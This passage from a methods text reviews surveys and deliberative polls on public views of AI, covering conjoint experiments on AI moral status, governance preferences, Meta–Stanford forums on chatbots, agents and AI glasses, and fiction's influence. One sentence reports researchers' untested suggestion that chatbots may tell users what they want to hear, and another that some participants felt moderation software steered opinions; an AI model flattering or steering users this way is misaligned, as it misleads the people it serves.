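A conjoint experiment can also show how people represent AI. If a humanlike body changes how people treat an AI, the body is part of the concept they are using, even if none of them would have written "body" in a free association task. This inference doesn't always hold, because price can affect which agent someone chooses without being part of their idea of what an agent is. It works best when the choice depends on what kind of thing the AI is, such as whether people can wrong it.

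In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024), 1,163 Americans on Prolific completed 13 tasks. In each, they read descriptions of two "artificial beings" and chose the one it would be more morally wrong to harm. The researchers varied 11 features, chosen from earlier studies and a pretest in which people rated 24 candidates. Each participant saw seven of the 11. The descriptions covered behaviour rather than inner life, for example "expresses emotions" instead of "feels emotions", so that people who think machines cannot feel could still answer.

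The table gives the AMCE of having each feature "to a great extent" instead of "not at all", except where it names another comparison:

| Feature | Effect on being chosen as more wrong to harm |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | +23.7 points |
| Expresses emotions | +22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | +17.6 |
| Humanlike body, instead of none | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | +12.2 |
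| Uses human language | +11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | +10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | +9.1 |
| Intelligent "to a great extent" instead of "somewhat" | +8.4 |
| Robot-like body, instead of none | +6.6 |

Beings made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments were 8 to 12 points less likely to be chosen than those made for companionship. The abstract lists the humanlike body first among the largest effects, but its effect was only the fifth largest.

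The ranking of the features depends partly on the levels each one had. Intelligence ranks near the bottom because it had no "not at all" level. The researchers left that level out because they thought a being with no intelligence could not have many of the other features. It is fairer to compare the step from "somewhat" to "to a great extent", which adds 8.4 points for intelligence, 7.5 for recognising emotions and 7.7 for cooperation. Intelligence may therefore matter about as much as the features that rank third and fourth.

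Ladak and colleagues conclude that people give the most moral consideration to AIs that seem well disposed towards humans, perhaps because people see AI as a threat. The effects of moral judgment and cooperation fit this explanation well. The effect of expressing emotions fits less clearly, because it may also suggest that a being can suffer, which would be a reason not to harm it even if it were unfriendly. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but the weaker effect of damage avoidance somewhat supports Ladak and colleagues' explanation, since a being that tries to avoid damage should also seem able to suffer.

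Participants also had to choose one being in every pair, even if they thought that harming a machine is never wrong. The results therefore show which AIs people would put first, but not how many people think that any AI deserves moral consideration. The word "harm" might also have caused problems if participants imagined kicking a robot in one case and deleting a program in the other. The researchers asked 20 new participants about this, and most gave reasons that concerned the AI itself, not the act.

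### Autonomy and feeling in one invented assistant

The four experiments on autonomy and sentience by Pauketat and colleagues were vignette experiments, in which each participant reads one short invented description and answers several questions about it. Vignette experiments vary fewer features than conjoint experiments but can measure several reactions to each.

Participants read about Corion, an assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In the autonomous version, a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, and Corion turns itself on and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze. All participants then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

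People inferred sentience from autonomy and autonomy from sentience. In the first experiment, Pauketat and colleagues told 254 participants only whether Corion was autonomous. Those who read that it was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, although the description was about independence and goals. In the second, 256 participants read only whether Corion was sentient, and those who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. These inferences were much weaker in the third and fourth experiments, which described both features to everyone.

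Ladak and colleagues hid four of the 11 features from each participant, so some people who read that a being was autonomous may have guessed that it also had feelings. Part of the 10.6-point effect of autonomy could therefore come from assumed sentience. Random assignment makes the displayed features vary independently, but it doesn't prevent participants from guessing the hidden ones.

The autonomous version of the vignettes made AI seem more threatening but also made people more willing to treat AIs well, a pattern that a single question would miss. Autonomy had a positive effect in Ladak and colleagues' study because they asked only about harm. If they had asked which of the two beings should be banned, autonomy might have counted against a being. The role of autonomy in people's concept of AI depends on the decision they face.

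Some results changed from one experiment to the next. Describing Corion as sentient increased support for banning advanced AI in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. In the fourth experiment, which had 1,451 participants, the researchers excluded 114 people who failed an attention check after reading that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, compared with 9 to 22 in each of the other groups. That was almost a quarter of the group, and those who remained were probably more attentive than people in the other groups, which weakens comparisons between them. But the third experiment excluded only four to seven people from each group, and in both experiments people showed the least moral consideration when Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient.

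### Rules for AI in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to study which rules for AI people want. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of proposals, three pairs each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in their purpose (protecting people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening innovation), in who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and in whether the rules would be national or international. The table shows the AMCEs in percentage points, with an asterisk where the effect could plausibly be zero:

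| Country | Safety, not innovation | Firms, not government | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | −1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |

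The 12.5-point gap in favor of safety understates how often it won when people had to choose between safety and innovation. The survey never showed two identical proposals, and in three of every seven pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so those pairs add nothing to the gap. In the other four, proposals for safety must have won by about 12.5 × 7/4 = 22 points, or 61% to 39%. By the same calculation, safety won in about 69% of these pairs in the United Kingdom and 51% in China.

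These are shares of choices, which may differ from shares of people, as the five residents show. The effect for safety is large, so a majority is unlikely to hold the opposite preference. For government and for international rules, the effects are only about 3 points, so a majority could. In Ines's building, speech had an effect of 5 points although three of the five residents preferred text. Lundgren and Tallberg's data could settle the question. About one pair in seven, or some 18,300 pairs, should differ only in purpose, and about as many should differ only in who develops the rules. Analyzing only those pairs would show what people choose when everything else is equal.

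Lundgren and Tallberg write that people prefer safety to innovation in all seven countries, but the estimates for India and China, though in the same direction, are too small to rule out chance. In India, weighting accounts for much of the uncertainty. Only 5% of the Indian respondents had little education, so the survey company gave some people weights as high as 17. The 2,060 Indian respondents therefore provide about as much information as 307 equally weighted ones. Without weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both countries, but the samples then represent mainly educated people who use the internet.

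The order of the tasks affected the answers. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the order of the three topics, and the preference for government over firms was 4.0 points stronger in the second block of tasks and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. The average over all three blocks is 2.9 points, so the preference in the first block must have been only about half a point. Many respondents seem to have formed this preference while answering, so it resembles a non-attitude more than a settled view. The preference for safety hardly changed from block to block.

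Respondents also chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time. This did not bias the AMCEs, because each level appeared equally often in both positions. Around 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the preferences only slightly stronger. Random choices pull every AMCE towards zero, so a conjoint experiment tends to understate the preferences of people who have them.

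A forced choice can make a mild preference look strong. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and aiming for safety raised the rating by only 0.22 points. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of 4. Most people would probably accept rules that promote innovation, but they choose safety when they can have only one.

"Safety" had a narrower meaning in this study than it often has in debates about advanced AI. The introductions to the three subjects mentioned job losses, biased policing, privacy violations and weapons that operate with little human oversight, but not a superintelligence that people cannot control. The 61% is therefore evidence about the harms of present-day AI, and quoting it as support for limits on AGI would be a mistake.

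Respondents' views of AI still affected their choices. Those who saw it as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety more strongly, whereas left-wing and right-wing respondents made similar choices. Preferences about safety varied less with what the rules covered than preferences about the other two attributes did. International rules had an advantage of 5.0 points for warfare but 1.6 for policing. Respondents clearly preferred government to firms in policing and warfare, but not in the workplace.

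Lundgren and Tallberg also argue that the policies of the leading AI powers differ from what citizens want. This claim depends on how one describes those policies as well as on the survey.

Ehret conducted an earlier conjoint experiment, *Public preferences for governing AI technology* (2022), in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China. It varied the economic and ethical features of AI systems instead of the features of the rules. Both economic and ethical features affected whether people wanted to restrict a system, and their relative importance differed by country. Lundgren and Tallberg cite this work when they suggest that hopes for economic growth explain why the preference for safety is weak in China and India.

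### A test against real votes

All these choices were hypothetical. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used a rare opportunity to compare such choices with real ones. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot which foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet that described each applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin and a few other features, so the researchers knew both what voters had read and how they had voted.

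In 2014, the researchers recruited 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities and asked them to judge invented applicants with the same features. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the survey, which differed in whether people saw one applicant or two, whether a table or a paragraph described the applicants, and whether people had to choose between two applicants.

In the real votes, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The survey version that showed two applicants side by side in a table and let people accept or reject each came closest to the real votes. Its estimates differed from the real effects by 2 percentage points on average and by 9 at most. The version most like the leaflets, a paragraph about one applicant,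 missed the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost entirely.

Hainmueller and colleagues think that people paid more attention when they had two applicants to compare. Of the respondents who saw applicants paired in a table, 56% accepted every applicant, compared with 72% of those who read single paragraphs. Attentive people who see no reason to discriminate also accept everyone, but the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference must come from the design.

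We should be less confident in the results for AI than the 2-point error suggests. Ladak and colleagues and Lundgren and Tallberg both made people choose one of two options. In the Swiss test, the version that did this had an average error of 4 points and exaggerated the advantage of long residence in Switzerland by up to 21 points. The 4-point average error is larger than the effects of government control and international rules in the pooled seven-country results, so those effects might even be reversed in a real vote, but the effect of safety is three times as large as that error.

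The sample mattered more than the design. When the researchers gave the forced-choice version to students and staff at a university in Zurich, the average error rose to 7 points, and the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared. This is a reason for caution about results from Prolific, whose users also differed from a more representative sample in their attitudes to sentient AI.

The experiments were also much better at estimating the effects of features than at predicting overall outcomes. Based on the paired table, voters would have rejected about 21% of the applicants, but they actually rejected 37%. A bank could therefore use a conjoint experiment to decide whether its agent should ask for approval, but not to forecast how many customers will sign up. Yamamoto told MIT News that real decisions depend partly on things a survey leaves out. For Ines, these might include a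 neighbour who lost money to a forged invoice.

The Swiss voters also knew what they were deciding, since they had met immigrants, knew what citizenship means and had voted in such referendums before. People who choose between AI agents are in a similar position only if they have used one. A bank could test this by running a conjoint experiment before it launches an agent, then offering customers randomly varied versions and comparing the results.

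To study how people treat artificial beings, researchers have to rely on machines that already exist. Ladak and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and others in which people hesitated more before switching off an agreeable robot than a disagreeable one. This is consistent with the strong effect of cooperation in Ladak and colleagues' results. Researchers could repeat the experiment with chatbots, varying how much emotion a chatbot expresses and recording whether users delete it when asked. That would test the ranking of features for chatbots, but it could not show how people would treat a being they believed could suffer.

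## Deliberative polling

Ines chose one of the bank's two agents after comparing little more than a price and an approval rule. She later formed a more detailed view over a weekend of reading, discussion and questions to a fraud investigator. Deliberative Polling measures views formed this way. The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed it in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it. Researchers have used it to study opinions on climate policy, taxes and voting rules, and since 2023 on AI chatbots, AI agents and AI glasses.

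### The procedure

Researchers begin with a baseline survey in which a large sample rates a set of proposals, usually from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). They also ask respondents whether they would be willing to attend a discussion event, then randomly assign those who are willing to an invited group or a control group.

Invited participants receive a briefing that explains the subject and gives arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks it for accuracy and balance. Participants then discuss the proposals in groups of about ten. In the Stanford events on AI, software moderates these discussions over video calls. It runs a queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who have said little, steps in when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda.

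Near the end of each discussion, the group writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The experts answer them in a session that everyone attends, and then the groups meet again. The participants and the control group then complete the survey a second time. Participants don't have to agree, and the result is the set of individual answers.

### Subtracting the control group's change

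People's ratings can change between two surveys even if they attend nothing. They may read the news, or the first survey may set them thinking. Researchers therefore subtract the control group's change from the participants' change, a calculation known as difference-in-differences:

D = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

P is the participants' average rating, C is the control group's, and the numbers stand for the first and second surveys.

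Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report these figures for a forum on chatbots that Meta, the owner of Facebook, held with the Stanford lab in October 2023. It brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. One proposal was that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user knows about it. In Spain, participants' average rating rose from 5.38 to 6.27, and the control group's rose from 5.35 to 5.55:

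D = (6.27 − 5.38) − (5.55 − 5.35) = 0.89 − 0.20 = 0.69

The published figure, from unrounded averages, is 0.70, and it is statistically significant.

In Germany, subtracting the control group's change removes most of an apparent effect. Participants there rated a second proposal, that chatbots should be humanlike even if the user does not know. Their average rating fell from 2.76 to 2.07, a drop of 0.69 that looks highly significant on its own. But the control group's average also fell, by 0.50, without any discussion. The remaining difference of 0.19 could easily be due to chance.

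The calculation assumes that participants would have changed as much as the control group if they had stayed at home. This assumption is more plausible in the United States, where the two groups' first ratings differed significantly on one of 36 proposals, than in Germany, where they differed on 13.

Chang and colleagues made 144 such comparisons across the four countries and found 30 significant ones. About seven would have appeared by chance if the forum had changed nothing, so it probably changed some views. Spain had 11 of the 30 and the United States had four. The largest effect was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points more among participants than in the control group.

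The Stanford lab stresses that unchanged opinions are also findings, because participants kept them after hearing opposing arguments. That is reasonable, but the average can also stay the same when participants' opinions move in opposite directions.

### Who takes part

The polling company YouGov recruited people for the 2023 forum from its own panels:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
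|---|---|---|
| Answered the baseline survey | 16,344 | – |
| Expressed interest in the event | 5,476 | 33.5% |
| Received an invitation | 3,974 | 72.6% |
| Took part | 1,545 | 38.9% |

The 1,502 interested people who were not invited formed the control group. If YouGov had invited everyone who was interested, and they had attended at the same rate, about 13% of those surveyed (0.335 × 0.389) would have taken part. The other 87% had all joined a panel to answer surveys, but they were either not interested or would not have come.

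Chang and colleagues state that their results generalise to each country's population because YouGov weighted them. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Fishkin likewise says that the four events revealed "the public's considered judgments". YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race, but not by interest in AI, which probably affects both who attends and what they think.

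About 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum in October 2023. More than two years later, Pew Research Center found that only about half of US adults used chatbots. Non-users in the forum were generally more cautious about the proposals, so a sample with too many users would make the public look more permissive than it is. For example, if 60% of users and 45% of non-users favour a proposal, a sample with 60% users would show 54% support, but support in a population with 30% users would be 49.5%. The views of users and non-users generally moved closer together during the discussions, which reduced this problem but did not remove it.

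The report's evidence that participants were typical is that their first ratings mostly resembled the control group's. But people in the control group had also said they wanted to attend, so this compares two sets of volunteers. A better test would compare participants with the 10,868 people who answered the same baseline survey and were not interested in attending. If the two groups' ratings were similar after weighting, the claim would be much stronger.

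The results also depend on who attended. Only 39% of invited people took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. Even if YouGov had divided the volunteers perfectly at random, those who gave up a weekend were probably keener than those who only had to fill in a questionnaire. Giving the second survey to invited people who stayed away would restore the original comparison, but it would measure the effect of being invited, not of attending. If the Spanish effect of 0.70 applied only to the 44% who attended, and those who stayed away changed as the control group did, the effect of being invited would be about 0.31.

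The 2023 results therefore describe the post-discussion views of people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The results may also hold for everyone else, but the weighting doesn't establish that.

### Chatbots that seem human

Chatbots can write as if they had feelings and a personality, and the 2023 forum asked whether they should. Participants placed themselves on a scale between chatbots that are never humanlike and chatbots that are as humanlike as possible, then rated the two proposals about whether the user knows. The table shows the percentage on the humanlike side, or in favour, before and after the event:

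| Country | Chatbots should be humanlike | If the user knows | Even if the user doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 47.5 → 48.2 | 52.7 → 63.4 | 27.2 → 23.6 |
| Germany | 41.9 → 39.6 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 17.1 → 14.8 |
| Spain | 37.7 → 53.7 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 18.0 → 18.8 |
| United States | 39.4 → 43.4 | 47.1 → 51.7 | 23.4 → 18.7 |

By the end of deliberation, majorities in all four countries accepted humanlike chatbots if users know what they are talking to, and at least 64% in each country opposed them if users don't. The general question about humanlike chatbots gave no clear answer outside Spain. A survey that asked only that question would have shown a divided public and missed the condition most participants agreed on.

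Chang and colleagues write that 16% of Spanish participants changed their minds about humanlike chatbots, but that figure is the net rise in support, from 37.7% to 53.7%. If 20% had moved towards support and 4% away from it, 24% would have changed their minds and the net rise would be the same. The forum surveyed the same people twice, so researchers can count the individual changes.

### Agents that ask first

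In October 2024, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and 1,033 people in a control group. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes agents as AI that responds to prompts by "performing actions for you, or on your behalf", and treats the five countries as five separate deliberations. Each country averaged about 177 participants, so a percentage for one country has a margin of error of at least 7 points, even before weighting.

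Participants considered 19 proposals. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that they wanted to choose what an agent remembers about them, rather than have it remember by default. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks on their own without making clear what they were doing. They more readily accepted agents helping with a user's personal relationships if the other person knew. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that they favoured humanlike agents that can respond to emotional cues. We can't tell from this whether opinion had warmed since 2023, because the countries and questions were different.

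A forum in November 2025 asked 503 people in the United States and India how AI agents should be used. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical and financial tasks. They became more open to those uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Both summaries say participants preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing them.

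Ines's bank would learn from this, since its agent handles money. But citing the forum as evidence that people accept financial agents would be a mistake. Participants were open to agents with safeguards, but the free agent Ines took pays bills under €200 without asking.

### Glasses that decide when to record

In the same month, Meta and Stanford held a separate forum on AI glasses, which can film and interpret what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes 550 participants in the United States and India. The US report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab covers 319 Americans, who rated, among other things, whether the glasses should always process the wearer's surroundings and decide for themselves when to record:

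| Answer | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% | +18.0 |
| In the middle | 13.8% | 7.4% | −6.4 |
| Support | 18.2% | 16.0% | −2.2 |
| Don't know | 13.3% | 3.9% | −9.4 |

Opposition rose by 18 points, but support fell by only about 2. Most of the rise matches a drop in the share of people who had no view or were in the middle. The table shows little evidence that many supporters changed sides, which a headline saying that discussion turned Americans against such glasses would suggest.

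However, the increase in people with an opinion doesn't explain the whole rise in opposition. Among people who gave a view, including those in the middle, opposition rose from 54.7/86.7 = 63% to 72.7/96.1 = 76%. If the people who stopped answering "don't know" had divided like everyone else at the start, opposition would have risen by about 6 points and support by about 2. Opposition rose three times as much, and support fell. Either the new opinions were unusually negative, or some people who already had a view became more negative, or both. A table comparing each person's first and second answers would show which of these happened.

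The US report gives the control group's ratings only from before the event, and only where the two groups differed. Some of the 18-point change may therefore have happened without the event, as the German control group's change did in 2023.

Participants also judged the same proposal for a world ten years from now in which many people wear AI glasses. Opposition rose from 60.0% to 71.2%, ending almost where it did for today's glasses. Some participants expected the technology to manage itself better by then, but they still worried about recording people without consent. The two questions at least specified how present and future glasses differ, which a general question about "advanced AI" would have left respondents to imagine.

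The US report misstates one change over time. It gives a fall of 9.7 points in the share of US participants who saw AI as having a positive impact on their lives, from 54.4% after the 2023 forum to 47.2% after the 2025 one, but those figures differ by 7.2 points. The sentence also attributes the later figure to the "Industry-Wide Forum", the name of the agents forum, which Meta lists as a separate event. It may have been copied from another report. Before the discussions, the share was 49.8% in 2023 and 38.2% in 2025, a fall of 11.6 points between two different samples.

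### The Colorado deliberation

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 Deliberative Poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. It involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use AI.

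Colorado's legislature had passed the law in 2024. The news outlet Government Technology reports that an amendment later moved its enforcement from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The law would require developers to protect consumers from foreseeable risks, including discrimination by algorithms. The deliberation therefore dealt with systems that predict and decide, such as software that helps a landlord choose between tenants, and left out generative AI.

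A briefing is especially valuable here. Pew found that Americans most often think of chatbots when they hear "AI", so an ordinary poll on "regulating AI" would get many answers about chatbots, which the Colorado event excluded. The Colorado sample was small, however. Even with random selection and equal weights, 52 people give a margin of error of almost 14 points, so the event could detect only very large majorities in the state.

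### Sponsors and the agenda

Meta has an interest in the results of the forums it helps organise, because its products include chatbots and AI glasses. It also chose the four countries for the 2023 event, all of which have many Meta users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab defends the forums mainly by pointing to their procedure, in which advisers from outside the companies check the briefing, experts with competing views answer questions, and participants can raise objections that the organisers did not foresee. For the forum on agents, academics and organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology examined the briefing. The lab also says that Meta is supporting independent researchers who will analyse the data from its forums.

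These checks make it harder to slip a misleading argument into the briefing, but they do less to control which questions the forum asks. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says the companies would gather feedback on "complex questions the AI industry is considering". A company that has decided to build agents will want to know how they should behave, and may not ask whether it should build them. The forum on glasses asked who should decide how people use them in public: the wearers, companies, governments, the AI assistant or nobody. None of the proposals would have kept the glasses out of public places altogether.

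Small groups write questions for the experts, so a participant who wants a ban can bring it up. But the second survey contains the same proposals as the first, so it doesn't separately measure support for ideas raised in the discussion. A sponsor could have one set of participants propose questions and a second set deliberate on them. Fishkin has suggested a similar approach, in which a small random sample helps set the agenda for a larger number of people.

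Sponsors can also choose what to emphasise. CDDRL's summary of the 2024 forum stressed transparency, consent and unease about agents that act unseen. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* begins with support for personalised AI, mentioned alongside "personal superintelligence on the horizon". This is compatible with the results, since participants did favour personalisation with controls, but they discussed agents that remember their preferences and were not asked to approve a superintelligence.

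### Pressure from the group

People may change their answers because they heard a good argument, or because eight others in the group disagreed with them. Fishkin argues that the design reduces pressure to conform because groups don't vote on a common position, the moderator gives everyone a chance to speak, and participants hear both sides. He also argues that people reason more accurately when they expect to explain themselves to others.

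The software itself may influence participants' opinions. After the forum on glasses, over 90% of US participants agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The question doesn't establish what that 20% had noticed.

If people simply conformed, differences between them should usually shrink, but this did not always happen in 2023. In Brazil, support for humanlike chatbots rose from 59.9% to 62.7% among men and fell from 52.7% to 48.8% among women, almost doubling the gap. In Germany, people aged 18 to 24 moved further from older participants on the same subject. The Brazilian figures are higher than those in the table above because the report calculates them differently, so only the direction of the change is comparable.

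Group influence also makes results less precise, whether or not it is a form of pressure. People who spend a weekend together hear the same remarks, so their later answers are no longer independent. If m people are in each group and their answers correlate at ρ, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 393 American participants in 2023 sat in groups of ten, and answers within a group had a correlation of 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 271 independent people (393/1.45). The report tests changes in opinion with t-tests that treat every person as independent, so some of its significant results may be less certain than they look.

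### Similar changes after talking to a chatbot

If opinions changed in Deliberative Polls mainly because of pressure from other people, a private conversation with a chatbot should change them in different ways. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared opinion changes in the two settings. They recruited 4,088 Americans on Prolific and used 65 proposals from four earlier Deliberative Polls, 36 from the 2023 forum on chatbots and the rest on climate, taxes, benefits and voting. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six language models, and rated them again.

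The researchers randomly assigned three-quarters of participants to discuss the topic and the rest to talk to the model about travel. The travel group matters because many of the proposals were about chatbots, and simply using one might change people's opinions of them. Conversations on the assigned topics lasted about ten minutes on average.

After the conversations, support for proposals tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the Deliberative Polls. This association was significant for the questions about chatbots and those about US politics, but it did not appear in the travel group. It was similar for all six models.

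This suggests that arguments and information account for at least part of the change in Deliberative Polls, since the chatbot users had no group to please. Group pressure may also contribute. A correlation between average changes is also weak evidence that any one person would end up with the same view after a weekend poll as after ten minutes with a chatbot.

Opinions converged after the polls but not after the conversations. On the chatbot questions, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the original poll and rose by 0.10 after the conversations. Across all the questions, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, though they did not test this, and the rise in disagreement was not clearly larger than in the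 travel group. Even so, convergence seems to depend on meeting other people, though the comparison doesn't show whether people converge because they understand each other better or because they conform.

### When the briefing supplies the concept

A briefing solves the referent problem, but like any description researchers give first, it also changes what people have in mind. If the bank tells Ines that an agent is software that performs actions on her behalf, she may stop picturing a clerk in her phone. A later survey can record her opinion of software that acts for her, but not the idea she had before the briefing.

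Fishkin replies that Deliberative Polling was always meant to estimate what people would think under good conditions, including having the subject explained to them, rather than what they think without help. This answers the objection when researchers want to know which rules people would support after thinking about them, but the method is still poorly suited to finding out what lay people already have in mind.

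Participants also learned more about terms than about how the technology works. In the US forum on glasses, the share who correctly identified what "frontier AI" means rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who knew what a hallucination is (a false or made-up output) rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. But the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40.0% to 47.2%, and the share who knew what data language models use rose from 12.0% to 13.4%, which could be chance. People can therefore reach a considered judgment about AI glasses with a mistaken mental model of the AI inside them. This matters little for some questions, such as whether strangers should be able to film people, but it would matter more for a proposal whose effects depend on how the system works, such as letting an agent pay known suppliers without approval.

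Researchers could measure both the original concept and the considered judgment by adding a short free association task before the briefing and after the event. They could also add a group that reads the briefing without discussing it. If that group's answers changed as much as the participants' did, the briefing alone would be enough to explain the average change.

### What transcripts could add

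The Stanford platform produces transcripts of the discussions, which contain much that the ratings leave out. In the forum on glasses, some participants said that society had already adapted to smartphones that record, and that similar manners would apply to glasses. Others objected that constant recording would "disrespect" people who did not want to be filmed. Both remarks connect AI with something familiar, the first with a device and the second with a breach of manners. Transcripts can also show where such comparisons come from, as when one participant referred to the film *Her*.

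Researchers could compare the transcripts with the briefing to find out which ideas participants brought with them. If an argument is missing from the briefing but comes up independently in many groups, people probably already had it in mind or could easily think of it. If an argument repeats the briefing's wording, participants may have picked it up there. Researchers should count groups as well as remarks, because one persuasive person can lead the rest of a group to repeat the same argument.

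Transcripts could also help explain changes in ratings. Suppose support for humanlike chatbots rose in Spanish groups that discussed loneliness and stayed the same in groups that didn't. This would suggest that the argument about loneliness had an effect, although people who already liked humanlike chatbots might have been more likely to raise it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to briefings with or without that argument.

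People in a group still share only some of what they think. Someone with 45 seconds to speak may give the reason that sounds best, and someone embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot may say nothing. A mental model interviewer could ask either of them to explain further, but the software moderator mainly keeps the discussion moving.

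## How fiction enters the answers

At Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, one small group discussed whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with a chatbot. The first speaker had no objection and cited *Her*, a film in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI voice assistant. Democracy Technologies, an online publication that observed the session, reports that another participant found the idea creepy but then suggested that such relationships might do less harm than prostitution. A researcher who saw only the ratings participants gave afterwards would not know that a film had come up.

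Fiction could shape public opinion of AI by supplying the images and categories people use, or by changing what they believe and want. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger.

### Two meanings of "anchoring"

Psychologists use the word "anchoring" for two different processes, and fiction could be involved in either.

In Moscovici's theory of social representations, anchoring means fitting something unfamiliar into a category people already have, as when someone who has never used an AI agent decides that it is a kind of robot. A related process, objectivation, turns an abstract idea into something concrete, for example when people picture "intelligence" as a metal figure with a face.

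Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used "anchoring" to describe how a starting value moves people's judgment towards it. In an experiment they published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

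If Ines calls the bank's AI agent a robot because she has seen robots in films, she has anchored it in Moscovici's sense, though she may still judge correctly how likely it is to pay a forged invoice. If she watches a film set in 2035 and then guesses an earlier date for superintelligence than she otherwise would have, she has anchored in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. Researchers can look for the first kind of anchoring in what people say, but to detect the second they have to compare people who started from different numbers.

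*Learning From Fiction* (2009), an article on technologies such as nanotechnology, argues that fiction can affect which developments people think most likely and how they weigh the risks. This is closer to Tversky and Kahneman's meaning, although a story can change a judgment without supplying a number.

### Films and robots in people's answers

Gerakopoulou and Christakis's study of Greek media students provides good evidence of anchoring in Moscovici's sense. The students listed 1,022 words in all and explained each one. The researchers put 141 of these in a category called Robot, which included "humanoids" and characters from science fiction. Technology had more than twice as many words (338), but the robot words came earliest on average. A word earned five points for first place in a student's list, four for second and so on. Robot averaged 3.94, or about second place, while Threats averaged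 2.75, slightly below third.

Gerakopoulou and Christakis argue that the robot makes AI familiar by giving it a body like ours, which an algorithm lacks. One student described a robot as "metal that takes 'life'". The abstract and results differ on which themes are peripheral, but Robot is in an ambiguous "grey area" in both, because students mentioned it early but less often than average.

We can't tell from this category how much of the students' image came from fiction, since it puts film characters and real robots together. They could also have got it from the news. Gerakopoulou and Christakis cite a study by Crépel and Cardon of about 30,000 English-language articles on AI from 2015 to 2019. The critical articles covered two separate topics, autonomous robots that people might not be able to control and algorithms that discriminate or spy.

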